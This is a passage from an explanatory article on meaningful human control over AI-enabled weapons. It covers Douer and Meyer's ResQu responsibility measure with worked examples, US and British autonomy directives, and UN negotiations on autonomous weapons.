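| People get whatever the machine cannot do, including emergencies | Fit the functions to the abilities of both | Can the operator handle the tracks if the software fails? |
| The machine acts but a person answers for the result | Consider authority and responsibility together | Can the person responsible for jamming actually stop it? |
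| The person cannot tell whether the machine is right | Treat the machine as a member of the team | Can the operator see the evidence for a label? |
| Functions depend on each other in hidden ways | Analyse the work as it unfolds | Do doubtful tracks pile up while the operator waits for the commander? |
| Changing the allocation makes the system less predictable | Weigh predictability against capability | Does the operator always know who is aiming the jammer? |

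Some of these questions can become constraints. For example, the base can reject a design if the responsible person can't stop the jammer. Predictability is more of a criterion, since Canellas and Haga describe it as a trade-off. So "meaningful human control" can be partly a constraint and partly a criterion.

The approach has limits because someone still has to decide how much work is "reasonable", and because a well-coordinated team can attack an unlawful target efficiently. At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested also asking how the system fails in a particular environment, since small changes in the input to statistical AI can greatly change its output. He also suggested asking whether investigators can audit the system's decisions afterwards.

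### How much does the person in charge contribute?

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model puts a number on one part of this problem, causal responsibility, which is the person's actual contribution to what the system does. For a weapon that labels targets and leaves the final decision to an operator, the formula is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the final action (fire or hold fire) and *Y* is the machine's label. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible outcomes, where *p* is each outcome's probability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the label is known. In the model, this remaining uncertainty comes from the person.

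Suppose the computer labels 100 of 1,000 tracks hostile. The operator must approve every shot and never fires at the other 900. If the operator approves 95 of the 100 proposals, the system fires at 9.5% of all tracks, and the uncertainty about whether it fires at any one track is 0.453 bits. Once the label is known, only the 100 proposals are still uncertain. Each has an entropy of 0.286 bits, so the average over all tracks is 0.1 × 0.286, or about 0.029 bits. The operator's share of the uncertainty is 0.029/0.453, or about 6%.

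| Proposals approved | Uncertainty before the label (bits) | Uncertainty after the label (bits) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.286 | 0.100 | 35% |
| 80 of 100 | 0.402 | 0.072 | 18% |
| 95 of 100 | 0.453 | 0.029 | 6% |
| 100 of 100 | 0.469 | 0 | 0% |

The operator has the same formal authority in every row, because nothing fires without approval.

Even a diligent operator can have a low share. Douer and Meyer modelled an ideal operator who knew exactly how good the machine was and combined its label with separate evidence. They measured each party's skill by the distance between its bell curves for targets and non-targets. Because a sensible operator defers to a much better machine, the person's share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as skilled, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as skilled. When the two were equally skilled,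 the share was 40–60% if both were good and 60–80% if both were poor.

The share rises when the person and the machine disagree about how bad each kind of error is. With a machine three times as skilled as the person, the share was under 10% when both used similar thresholds for firing, but 40–50% when their thresholds differed more than tenfold. Because the model leaves out deadlines, requiring human approval and allowing a human veto give the same share.

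ResQu is useful for finding approval steps that change almost nothing, but it doesn't measure good judgement. An operator who tossed a coin for each of the 100 proposals would also score about 35%. An operator who rejected only one proposal would score less than 2%, even if that rejection saved an airliner. A minimum score would also be a bad constraint, because the score falls as the machine improves, so a designer could meet the minimum by installing worse software.

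Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from a person's assigned duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. Someone who approves every strike without looking has zero causal responsibility but may still be to blame for not looking. They also warn that the law may unjustly blame an operator who had almost no influence. Their model also leaves out stress, fatigue and learning. In a system such as Aegis, it would count a rule the crew wrote beforehand as part of the machine's contribution.

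### American and British rules

American policy comes closest to the third position. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing when and where to release a weapon that finds its own targets. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

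Some of its requirements are more specific. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. Operators must have clear displays and procedures for switching functions off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need this review, as long as they select only equipment as targets and a person supervises them.

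The directive sets some requirements that cannot be traded and others that can. People who use these weapons must obey the law of war, and the directive does not allow that duty to be waived. But the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", so the Pentagon can give up a check on compliance to save time, though a separate legal review is still required. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, so it does not call for reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

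Human Rights Watch (2023) wants transparent reviews, few waivers, and laws that ban some weapons outright. It also points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that only proposes targets probably falls outside it, even if analysts accept nearly every proposal.

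The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public, and Military Times was still citing the 2023 text two weeks later.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, covers a revision of the military's targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine describes AI that initiates actions while people monitor, and suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The 2023 directive could allow a shift from human approval to monitoring if senior officials judged that level of involvement appropriate.

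The Pentagon's broader principles for responsible AI are weaker still, because they rest on a memo rather than a binding instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not prove that weapons are unsafe. But projects can leave the principles out of their requirements, so the principles do not work as constraints.

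British policy is similarly flexible. In a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide it by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. JSP 936, the ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers how defence organisations should apply that policy's ethical principles. One principle is that humans should be clearly responsible for an AI system's outcomes, with defined means of control throughout its life. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, so it should apply to targeting software as well as weapons. Douer and Meyer cite an older British position that no offensive system should attack targets without involving a human. The 2022 wording leaves more room for argument about when that person must be involved.

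### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an international instrument. Government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

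About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but that majority could not override an objection in Geneva.

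The ICRC proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest. A system that shoots down missiles could stay in the trade space if it met the restrictions, but a drone that selects soldiers to attack would be excluded no matter how few civilians it harmed.

The wording of such a ban would matter a great deal to weapon designers. A tank, for example, is equipment with people inside. If negotiators decide that attacking one counts as targeting people, the ban would cover much of what armies want to automate. Otherwise, it would mainly affect weapons aimed at people on foot.
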